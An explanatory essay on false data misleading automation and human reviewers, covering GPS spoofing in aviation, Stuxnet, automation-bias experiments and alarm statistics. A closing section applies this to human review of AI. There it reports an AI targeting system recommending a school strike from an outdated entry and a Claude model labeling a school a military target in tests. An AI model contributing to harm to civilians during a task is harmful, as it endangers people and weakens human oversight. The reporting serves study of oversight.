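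The connection is less clear in the crash of a medical plane in New Mexico on May 14, 2026. The plane hit a mountainside during military GPS jamming, killing all four people aboard. *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (ABC News, 2026) reports that an official notice had warned pilots about the jamming. A controller gave the crew headings and had the military stop jamming, but controllers allowed it to resume after the pilots said they could see the airport. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. The crew knew their GPS had failed and had other ways to navigate, so the jamming alone does not explain the crash.

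### How one false position spreads

When an aircraft is spoofed, its position on the pilots' map can jump by miles. The automation may then steer by the false position and turn the aircraft off its route. The aircraft also broadcasts that position by ADS-B, so controllers and other crews may see the aircraft in the wrong place.

GPS also supplies the time. If an aircraft's clock jumps, the ground system may reject the aircraft's text messages because their timestamps are wrong, according to CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the air traffic control industry's association. Murphy notes that many aircraft functions use GPS time without checking it against anything.

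An inertial reference system tracks an aircraft's position without any outside signal, by measuring accelerations and rotations and adding them up from a known starting point. Small errors accumulate, so many aircraft use GPS to correct the result. A false GPS position can then pull the inertial position toward it until the two agree. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, warns in *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference and Signal Manipulation* (2026) that false satellite data can "override more robust sensors." Comparing the two positions then can't expose the error, as on the Royal Majesty.

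The most dangerous effect is on the terrain warning system. Its basic functions rely on the radio altimeter, but a look-ahead function finds the aircraft's position on a stored map of terrain and warns if the flight path leads into the ground. If spoofing puts the aircraft among mountains, this function can sound a "PULL UP" warning when the aircraft is really over the sea. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026) also lists missing warnings among the possible effects. A false position over flat ground could prevent the function from warning of a real mountain.

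### Why some effects outlast the interference

When the aircraft leaves the affected area, the true signals return, but its systems may still hold false data. In Boeing's monitoring, 92% of affected flights had recovered from every symptom before landing. The other 8% had not:

90,532 × 0.08 ≈ 7,200 flights

Receivers recovered the correct time less often than the correct position. Only 77% of flights with a wrong date or time recovered the correct one, and for one type of receiver the figure was 45%. Murphy cautions that the receivers met different kinds of interference, so these figures do not show which receiver is best. IATA found that recovery often takes more than 30 minutes, based on a sample of about 370,000 flights. An airliner flying at 450 knots covers 225 nautical miles in 30 minutes.

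The delay can affect the later part of a long flight. *GNSS Vulnerabilities and Emerging Threats* (Berz, 2026) cites an analysis of 397 transatlantic flights that encountered spoofing over the Black Sea. About a tenth were still broadcasting the lowest grade of position quality when they reached oceanic airspace.

OPSGROUP's members were concerned that a receiver can appear to have recovered while it still holds false data, which casts doubt on any satellite-guided approach later in the flight. They also found that terrain warnings can remain faulty after GPS returns, so the crew may get a false warning hours after the interference, when they no longer expect one.

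### Counting affected flights

The available counts measure different things:

| Source of the count | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IATA | Data recorded from aircraft, not voluntary reports | 57.1 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2025 (provisional), 56.1 in 2024, 28.1 in 2021 |
| Boeing | Monitoring software on 777s and 787s | GPS trouble on about 30% of flights |
| SkAI Data Services, quoted by Hunt | The company's own tracking | About 900 flights affected per day in 2026 |
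| One control region near a conflict zone, in CANSO's guide | Controllers' reports, based on what crews told them | 2,653 events in 2024, of which 799 were spoofing |

IATA counts lost signals and is still developing a measure of spoofing, so the small rise from 2024 to 2025 gives little information about false positions. Boeing's share is high partly because long-haul jets cross many regions. The control region's count includes only events that crews reported.

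For a current picture, EASA ranks regions by the share of aircraft that broadcast a poor position quality. On November 25, 2026, the airspace around Ankara came first, and the list for the previous 30 days had 49 regions, from Norway to Myanmar. The quality value comes from the aircraft's own receiver, so a spoofed receiver could still broadcast a good one. EASA therefore also looks for impossible speeds. If an aircraft's reported position moved 60 nautical miles in 10 seconds, its speed would have to be:

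60 × 360 = 21,600 knots

Interference also occurs far from any war. On November 9, 2026, suspected GPS jamming affected dozens of aircraft over and around the Netherlands (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*).

### The order to climb

CANSO's guide opens with an example of what interference can cause. In April 2024, an aircraft was at 1,800 feet in clear weather, turning to land, when its ground proximity warning sounded. No other aircraft was above it when the crew abandoned the landing and climbed without clearance. The published procedure stopped at 2,000 feet, but the crew selected 6,000 and climbed so fast that they overshot to 6,500.

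Gerhard Berz, head of navigation at the European air traffic agency EUROCONTROL, told a September 2026 workshop of the UN aviation agency ICAO that such climbs were the most severe threat from interference. Controllers often do not know where the climb will end. The aircraft's computers also give terrain warnings priority over traffic alerts, so the pilots may get no warning that they are climbing toward another aircraft.

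Pilots learn to obey a terrain warning at once because they may have only seconds to avoid a real mountain. In *GPS/GNSS Jamming/Spoofing*, an FAA presentation, Clausnitzer (2024) describes how repeated false warnings force pilots to choose between ignoring them and flying a mandatory escape maneuver each time. Obeying every warning risks a collision with nearby aircraft, which endangers their passengers too. But the pilots' federation cautioned in an earlier bulletin, *GNSS interference on aircraft*, that pilots who get used to discounting warnings may also ignore a true one. OPSGROUP feared that this could undo decades of work on preventing crashes into terrain.

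Some pilots already discount terrain warnings. One told Hunt that crews sometimes have to switch off the alerts to silence them. The control region in CANSO's guide recorded 32 ground proximity warnings and nine uncoordinated climbs in 2024, so crews did not make such a climb after at least 23 of the warnings. The reports do not show whether those crews checked the warnings or had stopped believing them.

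One of the nine climbs brought the aircraft too close to another at about 38,000 feet. Mount Everest is about 29,000 feet high, so any terrain warning at that altitude must be false if the altimeters are right. Manufacturers and airlines could tell crews in advance to disregard look-ahead warnings above a certain altitude, once the crews have confirmed their altitude from a source that does not use GPS. At low altitude near mountains, in darkness or cloud, crews should still climb when warned, because a needless climb is usually less dangerous than ignoring a correct warning.

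The rule needs care, because on Aeroperú 603 the barometric altimeters were wrong and the terrain warning was right. That warning relied on the radio altimeter, which GPS spoofing does not affect. Pilots therefore need to know whether a warning comes from the radio altimeter or the stored map, and a cockpit display could show the source.

### What the three organizations advise

| | EASA | IATA | IFALPA |
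|---|---|---|---|
| During the flight | Compare position and time with sources that do not use satellites | Check the position with a controller before troubleshooting | Have alternative navigation procedures ready |
| False terrain warnings | Tell the controller "GNSS PULL UP" when climbing, and follow the manufacturer's instructions | Give controllers a ground-based alert for aircraft that are too low | Train crews in known effects and required actions |
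| After the flight | Report what happened | Log the effects and send data to the manufacturer | Reset the aircraft's systems on the ground |

All three want countries to keep their ground-based navigation aids, but none gives pilots a general rule for when to disregard a terrain warning. EASA leaves this guidance to manufacturers, which makes sense because aircraft use GPS in different ways. But two crews in the same airspace may then respond differently to the same warning, which CANSO lists as a problem for controllers.

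The new radio phrase lets a controller start moving other traffic as soon as the climb begins. It came late, since EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2024) had described these climbs two years earlier. The phrase also does not reduce the number of needless climbs.

IATA's ground-based alert comes closer to solving the pilots' problem, because it gives a second person, the controller, a way to check. A computer compares the pressure altitude sent by the aircraft's transponder with the minimum safe altitude for the area. But that minimum depends on the aircraft's position, so spoofing can falsify the comparison if the controller's system takes the position from the aircraft's own broadcast. Radar avoids this, although CANSO notes that some radars use GPS for timing and can lose their tracks when GPS fails.

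The pilots' federation recommends the most direct remedy for lingering false data, a ground reset after every flight on which the crew suspected interference. The reset takes time between flights and cannot help during the rest of the affected flight, but it keeps the next crew from starting with contaminated systems.

### Defenses on the aircraft and the ground

Inertial navigation is the best short-term backup, provided that the aircraft also keeps an inertial position that GPS has not corrected. Airliners' systems typically drift by no more than about 2 nautical miles per hour:

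2 × 0.5 hours = 1 nautical mile

2 × 6 hours = 12 nautical miles

The first error is acceptable in cruise, but the second is too large for closely spaced ocean routes. Over land, the aircraft can correct the drift by measuring its distance from several ground stations. CANSO warns that the remaining stations are often too few for continuous precise navigation, so a country that closes them to save money also removes an independent source of position data.

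Software can reject positions and times that jump further than an aircraft could travel or a clock could drift. A slow error may stay within these limits, so positions and times have to be compared throughout the flight with other sources, including some that GPS does not correct. EASA's bulletin also adds standard wording for a pilot to ask a controller for the time, to check a clock that may be wrong.

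Better receivers would detect more false signals. Europe's Galileo satellites now let users verify that navigation data is genuine, and special antennas can filter out spoofed signals. But verification cannot restore a signal that a jammer has blocked, and Murphy expects aircraft to keep needing other sources of position and time. Ramsey Faragher, head of the Royal Institute of Navigation, told Hunt that future designs should let crews isolate the GPS receiver from every other system. Clausnitzer says crews may be unable to do this on some current aircraft.

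Crews can learn from shared reports where to expect interference. Tablet maps can now show recent interference along a route, but not current interference. Official notices are harder to use because authorities file them under 18 different codes, so the filters airlines use to find them fail. EASA says airlines need not report jamming that had no effect on safety, but it wants them to report every spoofing event. This division is sensible because broadcast data already reveals most jamming, while a crew may be the first to see a new effect of spoofing.

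### When the operator's screen shows a healthy plant

In a factory or power plant, an attacker who gets into the control system may be able to damage equipment and falsify the operators' screens at the same time. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010. While it interfered with centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, it showed the operators readings recorded during normal running. Outside analysts estimate that the plant replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, but they had to infer how many of these replacements were due to Stuxnet.

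Recorded readings replayed as current data pass most of the checks a careful operator would make. They are in the normal range, agree with one another and vary naturally, because they were accurate when recorded.

But a recording cannot respond to what the operator does. If someone makes a small, safe change to a setting and the readings do not follow, the operator has reason to distrust the screen. A separate computer can also look for exact repeats. If the last digit of a reading varies at random, the chance that 20 readings in a row match an earlier 20 is:

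(1 ÷ 10)²⁰, or one in 100 billion billion

Neither test would catch false values from a program that simulates realistic responses. A stronger defense is an instrument that is not connected to the control system, such as a vibration sensor with its own wiring and display, or a mechanical gauge that a worker reads beside the machine. Automatic shutdown equipment needs separate sensors for the same reason.

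More recent attacks have mostly been cruder. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies warned that pro-Russian groups were reaching control screens over the internet at water, energy and food facilities. The intruders had changed settings, switched off alarms and sometimes left operators unable to see the process. As with jamming, operators can tell that a blank screen is useless, and can go to the equipment and run it by hand. To do that safely, they need gauges at the equipment that work without the control system, and practice using them.

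## Testing what reviewers notice

An independent gauge protects a plant or an aircraft only if someone looks at it, believes it and acts in time. Designers often assume that someone will. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested this assumption in simulators by giving people false messages alongside accurate instruments and counting how many notice the error.

### A fire warning that nothing else confirmed

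In one experiment, 25 airline pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. Virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine, even though, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

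In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who ran the experiment, define automation bias as the habit of relying on an automated cue instead of actively looking for information. It can lead to an *omission error*, in which someone misses a problem because the automation did not report it. It can also lead to a *commission error*, in which someone follows a wrong message without checking it or despite evidence against it, as happened when a healthy engine was shut down.

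The pilots had some reason to act as they did. A real engine fire is dangerous and an airliner can fly with one engine shut down, so ignoring a true warning would usually be worse than obeying a false one. Aviation Today also suggests that self-doubt may play a part, because pilots who have not followed events closely may assume they missed something. But checking the other indicators takes only seconds and could have changed the decision.

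Mosier and colleagues also found that when the pilots explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Crews interviewed after an incident may therefore describe cues that never appeared.

The researchers tried to make some pilots feel accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers found the pattern by looking back through the data, and those pilots may have been more careful anyway.

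### Wrong advice from a mostly reliable aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with Mosier, measured both kinds of error in a simpler task. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed buttons in response to 100 events. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

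Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events (3%), while students with it missed 2.44 (41%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. Yet the aid raised the total score from about 84% correct to about 89%. An organization that looked only at the total would conclude that the aid was a success and not see how rarely people caught its mistakes.

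On average, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, thinking its instructions were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, so too much trust does not fully explain their errors. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, so doubt may help, but this was only a correlation.

A second experiment tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Only the type of training made a significant difference to how many wrong instructions they followed:

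| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told that they could check the aid | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check it | 3.31 |
| Taught about both kinds of error, and told that they must check | 2.59 |

Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction did not help, and neither did a second person. No remedy reduced the number of unannounced events that people missed, which averaged 1.85 out of six, or 31%. If two people missed events independently at that rate, both would miss:

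0.31 × 0.31 ≈ 10%

With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, an improvement that large should have been visible. Partners probably missed many of the same events because both were waiting for the aid. The second person was also busy with 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a copilot's other duties. Skitka adds that a parallel study of professional crews found automation bias in pairs too, though it had no solo pilots for comparison.

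Teaching people about the errors takes little effort and is worth doing, but the students who received that training still followed 43% of the wrong instructions in a test immediately afterward.

### Rehearsed and unexpected emergencies

Those experiments tested whether people noticed that a message was wrong. A reviewer who notices must also respond correctly, often with skills practiced under very different conditions. Airline pilots, for example, regularly rehearse emergencies in simulators, but they often know what is coming.

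*The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013) tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots on a stall, a wind shear and an engine failure at takeoff. The pilots responded quickly and consistently when these events came in the form they rehearse, but more slowly and with wide variation between pilots when the events came unexpectedly. However, *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) points out that the study did not report checking whether the pilots were really surprised.

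Their own experiment included that check. Twenty airline pilots, with an average of almost 7,000 flying hours, practiced recovering from stalls and other upsets in a moving simulator. Each then faced the same stall twice. In one flight, the experimenters announced it. In the other, they told the pilot that he was about to judge an illusion of tilting and, just as the stall began, asked him to rate his motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles. On a scale of 0 to 10, the pilots rated their surprise at 1.4 in the announced stall and 8.4 in the unannounced one.

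| Response | Announced stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first control input | 2.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Lowered the nose before making large roll or rudder inputs | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Switched off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered the nose enough, and for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

When surprised, 14 of the 20 pilots followed the procedure less well, and none followed it better. Most of those who failed to lower the nose first may not have been pulling up. One, for example, pushed the nose fully down but rolled the wings level at the same time. All 20 recovered, losing an average of only about 185 feet more altitude when surprised.

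Some of the two-second delay came from the sickness scale, which drew the pilots' eyes away from the displays. That makes the delay a poor measure of surprise by itself, but a real fault can also occur while a pilot is looking elsewhere. The lapses in procedure are harder to dismiss, because the pilots had practiced the recovery in the same session.

Less predictable training appears to help. Landman (2018) randomly assigned 20 airline pilots to predictable exercises or to unpredictable and varied ones. The pilots with unpredictable training did better in a later surprise test, while the groups did equally well in tests without a surprise. Landman (2023) let some pilots cause a stall themselves and feel it develop, while others had to recover at once from a paused situation. In a surprise test, the pilots who had felt the stall develop lowered the nose less aggressively but felt more time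 pressure. They also recognized the signs of a stall better, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Airlines also teach pilots methods for managing their surprise. For *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*, Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues interviewed ten people about one of these methods. Interviews can show whether pilots find a method useful, but not whether it improves their flying.

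### Why most alarms can be false

If people miss silent faults, an obvious remedy is a monitor that checks the readings and sounds an alarm. The monitor can flag a bad reading (a *hit*), fail to flag a bad reading (a *miss*), flag a good reading (a *false alarm*), or correctly stay silent when the reading is good.

Suppose that 1 reading in 10,000 is wrong, and that the monitor catches 90% of the wrong readings and falsely flags 1% of the good ones. In a million readings:

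| | Monitor sounds an alarm | Monitor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong readings | 90 hits | 10 misses |
| 999,900 good readings | 9,999 false alarms | 989,901 correct silences |

The share of alarms that are real is:

90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real, even though the monitor judges 99% of good readings correctly. Good readings are so common that 1% of them far outnumber all the faults. Catching more faults barely changes this, but cutting the false alarms does:

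| Faults caught | Good readings flagged | Hits per million readings | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 50 | 100 | 33% |

Making a monitor less sensitive usually reduces false alarms but also causes it to miss some faults. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many alarms reviewers investigate. If they investigate only 10% of the first monitor's alarms, they find 9 faults per million readings. If the third monitor's alarms are rare enough that they investigate 80%, they find 56 per million, even though that monitor catches fewer faults.

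Those response rates are illustrative, but false alarms do make people less responsive. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots performed a tracking task while an alert warned them of conflicts with other aircraft. As false alerts became more frequent, the students complied less and their tracking improved. Ignoring a poor alarm was reasonable because it left them more attention for tracking, but it also made them more likely to ignore a true alert.

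### The Washington Metro collision

On June 22, 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The railway located trains with track circuits, each of which sent an electrical signal through a section of rail to a receiver. When a train was in the section, its wheels connected the two rails and kept the signal from reaching the receiver, so the section was marked as occupied.

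A fault on the section where the first train had stopped let a stray signal reach the receiver by another route. The section therefore appeared empty, and the automatic controls commanded the following train to run at full speed. Its operator braked when she saw the stopped train, but too late to avoid a collision. Workers had replaced part of the section's circuit five days earlier, and other trains had since crossed the section undetected.

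The train controls did not detect this fault, but a computer at the control center compared neighboring sections and raised an alarm if a train seemed to skip one. Controllers received so many track-circuit alarms in ordinary service that they had become used to clearing them. The NTSB investigated and concluded that the alarms were too frequent to be effective as warnings.

The controllers could not have investigated every alarm at once, but a computer could have sorted them. Repetition is useful evidence because a broken circuit keeps failing. With the monitor in the example above, a wrong reading is 90 times as likely as a good one to set off an alarm (90% against 1%). Each alarm from the same circuit therefore multiplies the odds of a real fault by 90:

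After one alarm: (1 ÷ 9,999) × 90 ≈ 0.009, or about 1 in 100

After two: 0.009 × 90 ≈ 0.8, or a little under even odds

After three: 0.8 × 90 ≈ 73 to 1

This works only if false alarms occur independently. A badly adjusted monitor may give the same false alarm for every train, but it also needs repair, so three alarms in a row from one circuit are a good reason to send a technician and slow the trains in the meantime.

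### Designing a sound test

A manufacturer or operator can find out how its own reviewers respond by introducing a fault in a simulator or a safe copy of the system. The details largely determine whether the result means anything:

1. *Inject the fault at the sensor.* Change the vane angle or the trapped pressure, and let the software produce every effect that follows. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS moved the stabilizer but left out the alarms that a bad vane would also have set off.
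2. *Do not announce it.* Place it in an ordinary session, at a time when people have other work, and vary the fault so that early participants cannot warn later ones.
3. *Use ordinary crews.* Include people with little experience and people who last trained months ago.
4. *Include false alarms and sessions with no fault.* A crew that shuts down everything at the first warning would otherwise get a perfect score.
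5. *Record three times separately:* when people notice that something is wrong, when they identify the faulty reading, and when they complete the correct action.
6. *Record what people do and look at.* Mosier's pilots show why their own accounts are not enough.

Test pilots are a poor substitute for ordinary crews. In a small study that Werfelman (2023) describes, airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to unreliable airspeed. In *Human Factors Information and Processes*, a review for the FAA, Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024) explain that experts diagnose and solve problems differently from novices. *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025), from the manufacturers' association GAMA, calls the use of representative users a core best practice.

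There is less agreement about who counts as representative. A 2020 US law requires certain FAA evaluations to include pilots from foreign airlines. Cardosi and colleagues, and several FAA staff they interviewed, warn that differences in training, language and culture would make the results harder to interpret. They are right, but manufacturers sell the same aircraft around the world, so some of those differences will be present when a fault occurs. Testing more crews and reporting each group's results separately would be better than leaving some groups out.

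Timing the first reaction separately from the correction matters because a quick first reaction can be wrong or too weak. Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023), in *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures*, another review for the FAA, cite a 1986 study of ground-proximity warnings. Pilots responded within about five seconds, but many then pulled up too slowly and too gently to have cleared the terrain. In a 1997 simulator experiment on small aircraft, 25 general-aviation pilots faced a runaway pitch trim that they could correct only by pulling a circuit breaker. They took an average of 10.5 seconds to react and another 35.4 seconds to pull the breaker. That second interval ranged from 5 to 110 seconds, so a design that allowed only for the average would have given many pilots too little time. Only three pilots chose the best sequence of actions.

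The same experiment shows why a test should include slow faults. Pilots easily detected a sudden roll of 6 degrees per second but had the most difficulty diagnosing a change in pitch of 0.2 degrees per second.

A good test can also compare displays. In a French experiment that Cardosi and colleagues describe, an automatic function unexpectedly leveled the aircraft during a descent. Only 7 of 16 pilots worked out why and slowed down, taking an average of 18 seconds. When the display showed the conflict between their settings and the automation, all the pilots responded correctly. This comparison gives the designer something to fix, while a count of the pilots who failed may lead only to more training.

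### How many crews are enough?

Suppose that 30 crews take the test and all of them handle the fault correctly. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no failures would be:

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%

A rate of 10% is therefore just unlikely enough to rule out at the usual 95% confidence level, and anything slightly lower remains possible. The exact limit for a given number of crews is:

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of crews)

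For larger tests, 3 divided by the number of crews gives almost the same answer.

| Crews tested, with no failures | Failure rate that the result still allows |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If 1 of the 30 crews fails, the limit rises to about 15%. These figures are valid only if the crews are a random sample of those who will face the fault. Thirty volunteers from one airline's training department would support a weaker conclusion.

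Cardosi and colleagues report that when the FAA has pilots try out a new or modified aircraft to decide what training it requires, two or three crews usually take part in addition to the agency's own pilots. That may be enough to find an obvious problem. If half of all crews would fail to handle a fault, there is an 88% chance that at least one of three crews will fail. But three crews are far too few to show that a problem is rare, so a test this small is most useful for showing that a design needs to change.

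### From the simulator to real operations

Simulator results may be too optimistic or too pessimistic. People in a simulator are usually rested. They know somebody is watching, and they expect trouble. In Skitka's first experiment, the aid made 12 mistakes in one session, while a pilot may go years without encountering a silent sensor fault. Landman's pilots had practiced stalls that same day and reported no significant increase in anxiety when surprised, so the experiment did not reproduce the fear of a real emergency.

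A mistake in a simulator harms no one, so students working for course credit may have checked less carefully than an operator whose plant could explode. Researchers also choose situations that are likely to mislead people, so the error rates they measure do not show how often people err in ordinary work.

Cardosi and colleagues conclude that simulator performance should count as the "best case." Evidence from real flights mostly supports this for response times and procedures. In the two 737 MAX crashes, the captains took 11 and 12 seconds to counter the first nose-down movement, close to the average in the 1997 trim experiment. None of the 13 crews in the BEA's airspeed cases showed signs of applying the memorized steps.

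Accidents and safety reports have their own bias, because uneventful recoveries attract less attention. Chandra and colleagues cite an analysis of 107 reports of abnormal events and emergencies, which found that crews handled only about a quarter of these events well. Crews may be more likely to report flights that went badly, so the share handled well across all emergencies could be higher. The analysis also found that crews generally resolved the emergencies they had trained for and often struggled with others, which agrees with the experiments.

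The general patterns therefore carry over to real operations better than the numbers do. We can reasonably expect surprise to slow people down and some of them to follow a wrong message, but the 4.1 seconds from a simulated stall is not a reliable estimate of how long a tired crew will need at night.

### What regulators assume about pilots

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the agency's general rule on aircraft systems. Since September 2024, manufacturers seeking approval for a new design have had to limit the chance of a catastrophe from two failures when either one could remain hidden for more than one flight. The previous rules could allow an aircraft into service with a hidden failure that could cause a disaster if combined with just one more. The change should reduce the number of silent faults that crews have to deal with.

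Guidance issued with the rule covers the crew's part. If a safety analysis depends on pilots responding to a failure, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* asks the manufacturer to verify three things:

- The aircraft really provides the expected warning, in all the relevant conditions.
- The crew will recognize it.
- The crew can reasonably be expected to do what is needed in time.

If the crew may not respond as expected, the manufacturer has to consider the consequences and identify what to change. When it cannot confirm an important assumption, it should add a safety margin or show that the conclusion holds even if the assumption is wrong. In 2014, before Boeing raised the limit on MCAS, the NTSB recommended that the FAA give its engineers guidance on justifying such assumptions.

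These requirements are sensible, but the guidance leaves much to judgment. Manufacturers verify the three points by consulting engineers, pilots and other specialists, and in complex cases their conclusions "may need to be confirmed" by tests. If the warnings seem recognizable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis can assume the crew will respond successfully. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error, so the analysis includes no estimate of how often the response will fail.

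A calculation shows how much can depend on that judgment. Suppose that a failure occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and becomes catastrophic if the crew does not respond. If 10% of crews fail to respond, which is about the highest rate that 30 successful tests leave possible, the rate of catastrophes is:

(1 ÷ 100,000) × 0.10 = 1 in a million flight hours

The FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion, a thousand times lower. Meeting it would require that no more than 1 crew in 10,000 fail. To demonstrate that, a manufacturer would have to test about 30,000 crews without a failure, which no one will do. When a crew's mistake would be catastrophic, it is safer to make the equipment failure rarer or limit its effects, as the FAA required for the redesigned MAX.

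The assumed response times also rest on limited evidence. Chandra and colleagues quote FAA flight-test guidance that adds a delay between when a pilot recognizes an autopilot fault and when they start to correct it. The delay is three seconds in climb, cruise or descent, and one second in takeoff and approach, when pilots should be watching closely. These delays cannot be compared directly with the 10.5 seconds in the trim experiment, which included the time to notice the fault. Noticing may take up most of the response time when a fault is silent.

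Cardosi and colleagues trace another common figure, 8 to 11 seconds for an alert that requires immediate action, to simulator studies of one aircraft in the early 1980s:

| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Detect the message | 2 to 3 seconds |
| Decide what to do | 5 to 6 seconds |
| Begin the response | 1 to 2 seconds |

That figure applies when a message identifies the problem. People can respond faster when they have time to prepare. In tests of a collision-avoidance system, pilots who had received a traffic alert 40 seconds earlier responded to the command to climb or descend in under 2 seconds. Unusual and complex faults take longer. In its simulations of the flight that ditched in the Hudson River in 2009, the NTSB allowed 35 seconds after the bird strike for a crew to understand the situation and decide what to do.

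Manufacturers hold more data, but they treat it as proprietary and rarely publish it. Cardosi and colleagues found no valid method or data source for reliably predicting how pilots will behave in actual operations. They recommend collecting performance data from airline safety reports with the names removed, though the cost and existing confidentiality agreements could prevent this.

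## Applying the same checks to human review of AI

Bad data can mislead the reviewer of an AI system in two ways. The AI and the reviewer may work from the same false information, as the Birgenair captain and his autopilot did. Or the reviewer may know what the AI did only from the AI's own report, which makes the AI part of the signal chain. Correcting the source data helps with the first problem, but the AI's report can still leave something out.

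### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Researchers who document civilian deaths have identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. The Associated Press reconstructed the attack from video, human rights reports and interviews, and reported that at least one US missile struck the school. President Trump responded, "I don't think it was us," according to the AP story, carried by 95.5 WSB as *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026).

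The US military used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir, throughout the campaign. Senior officials said it helped identify priority targets and choose weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

How the school became a target is less certain, because the detailed accounts come from unnamed officials. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes what officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg. They said US databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The old entry went into Maven, which recommended the site as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records,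 though it is unclear why.

The claim that the entry was out of date is the best-supported part of this account. Commercial satellite images indicate that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the neighboring base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. Without the review itself, it is harder to confirm what Maven's users believed about the software.

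Like a stuck sensor, the database entry had presumably been right once but stayed the same while the site changed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite photos. A careful reviewer who saw only the old entry would have agreed with Maven, just as a reviewer who relies on the same sensor as an automated system cannot see that sensor's faults. Recent images, the school's website and Google Maps were independent of that entry.

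The officials said that the pace of the opening assault, more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, left less time for confirmation. As an illustration, suppose that comparing old and new images takes an analyst half an hour per site:

1,000 × 0.5 = 500 hours

Twenty-five analysts would need 20 hours each. That is hard to manage on the first day of a war, but the entry had been wrong for years, so analysts could have done most of the work earlier. The officials also said that US Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody from such a team reviewed the site before the launch.

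Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for finding gaps in the intelligence. It also said there was no evidence that its software had failed. A person familiar with the work said the company has since added features that check the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. Such features need access to information outside the targeting database, because an outdated entry can be internally consistent.

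Anthropic's AI model Claude was reportedly part of Maven at the time and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role Claude had played, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*. Human review is a weak safeguard if the reviewer relies on the same database entry. In November, the testing company Vals AI published results for a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, which labeled a primary school in Iran a military target between 69% and 72% of the time in simulations, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). These results are a reason for concern about using such models for targeting,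 but they do not show what an earlier model did in February.

The Pentagon has published no findings. Members of Congress demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that officials intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections (cited in DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). It was still unreleased on November 26 (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by not doing everything feasible to verify the target. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require.

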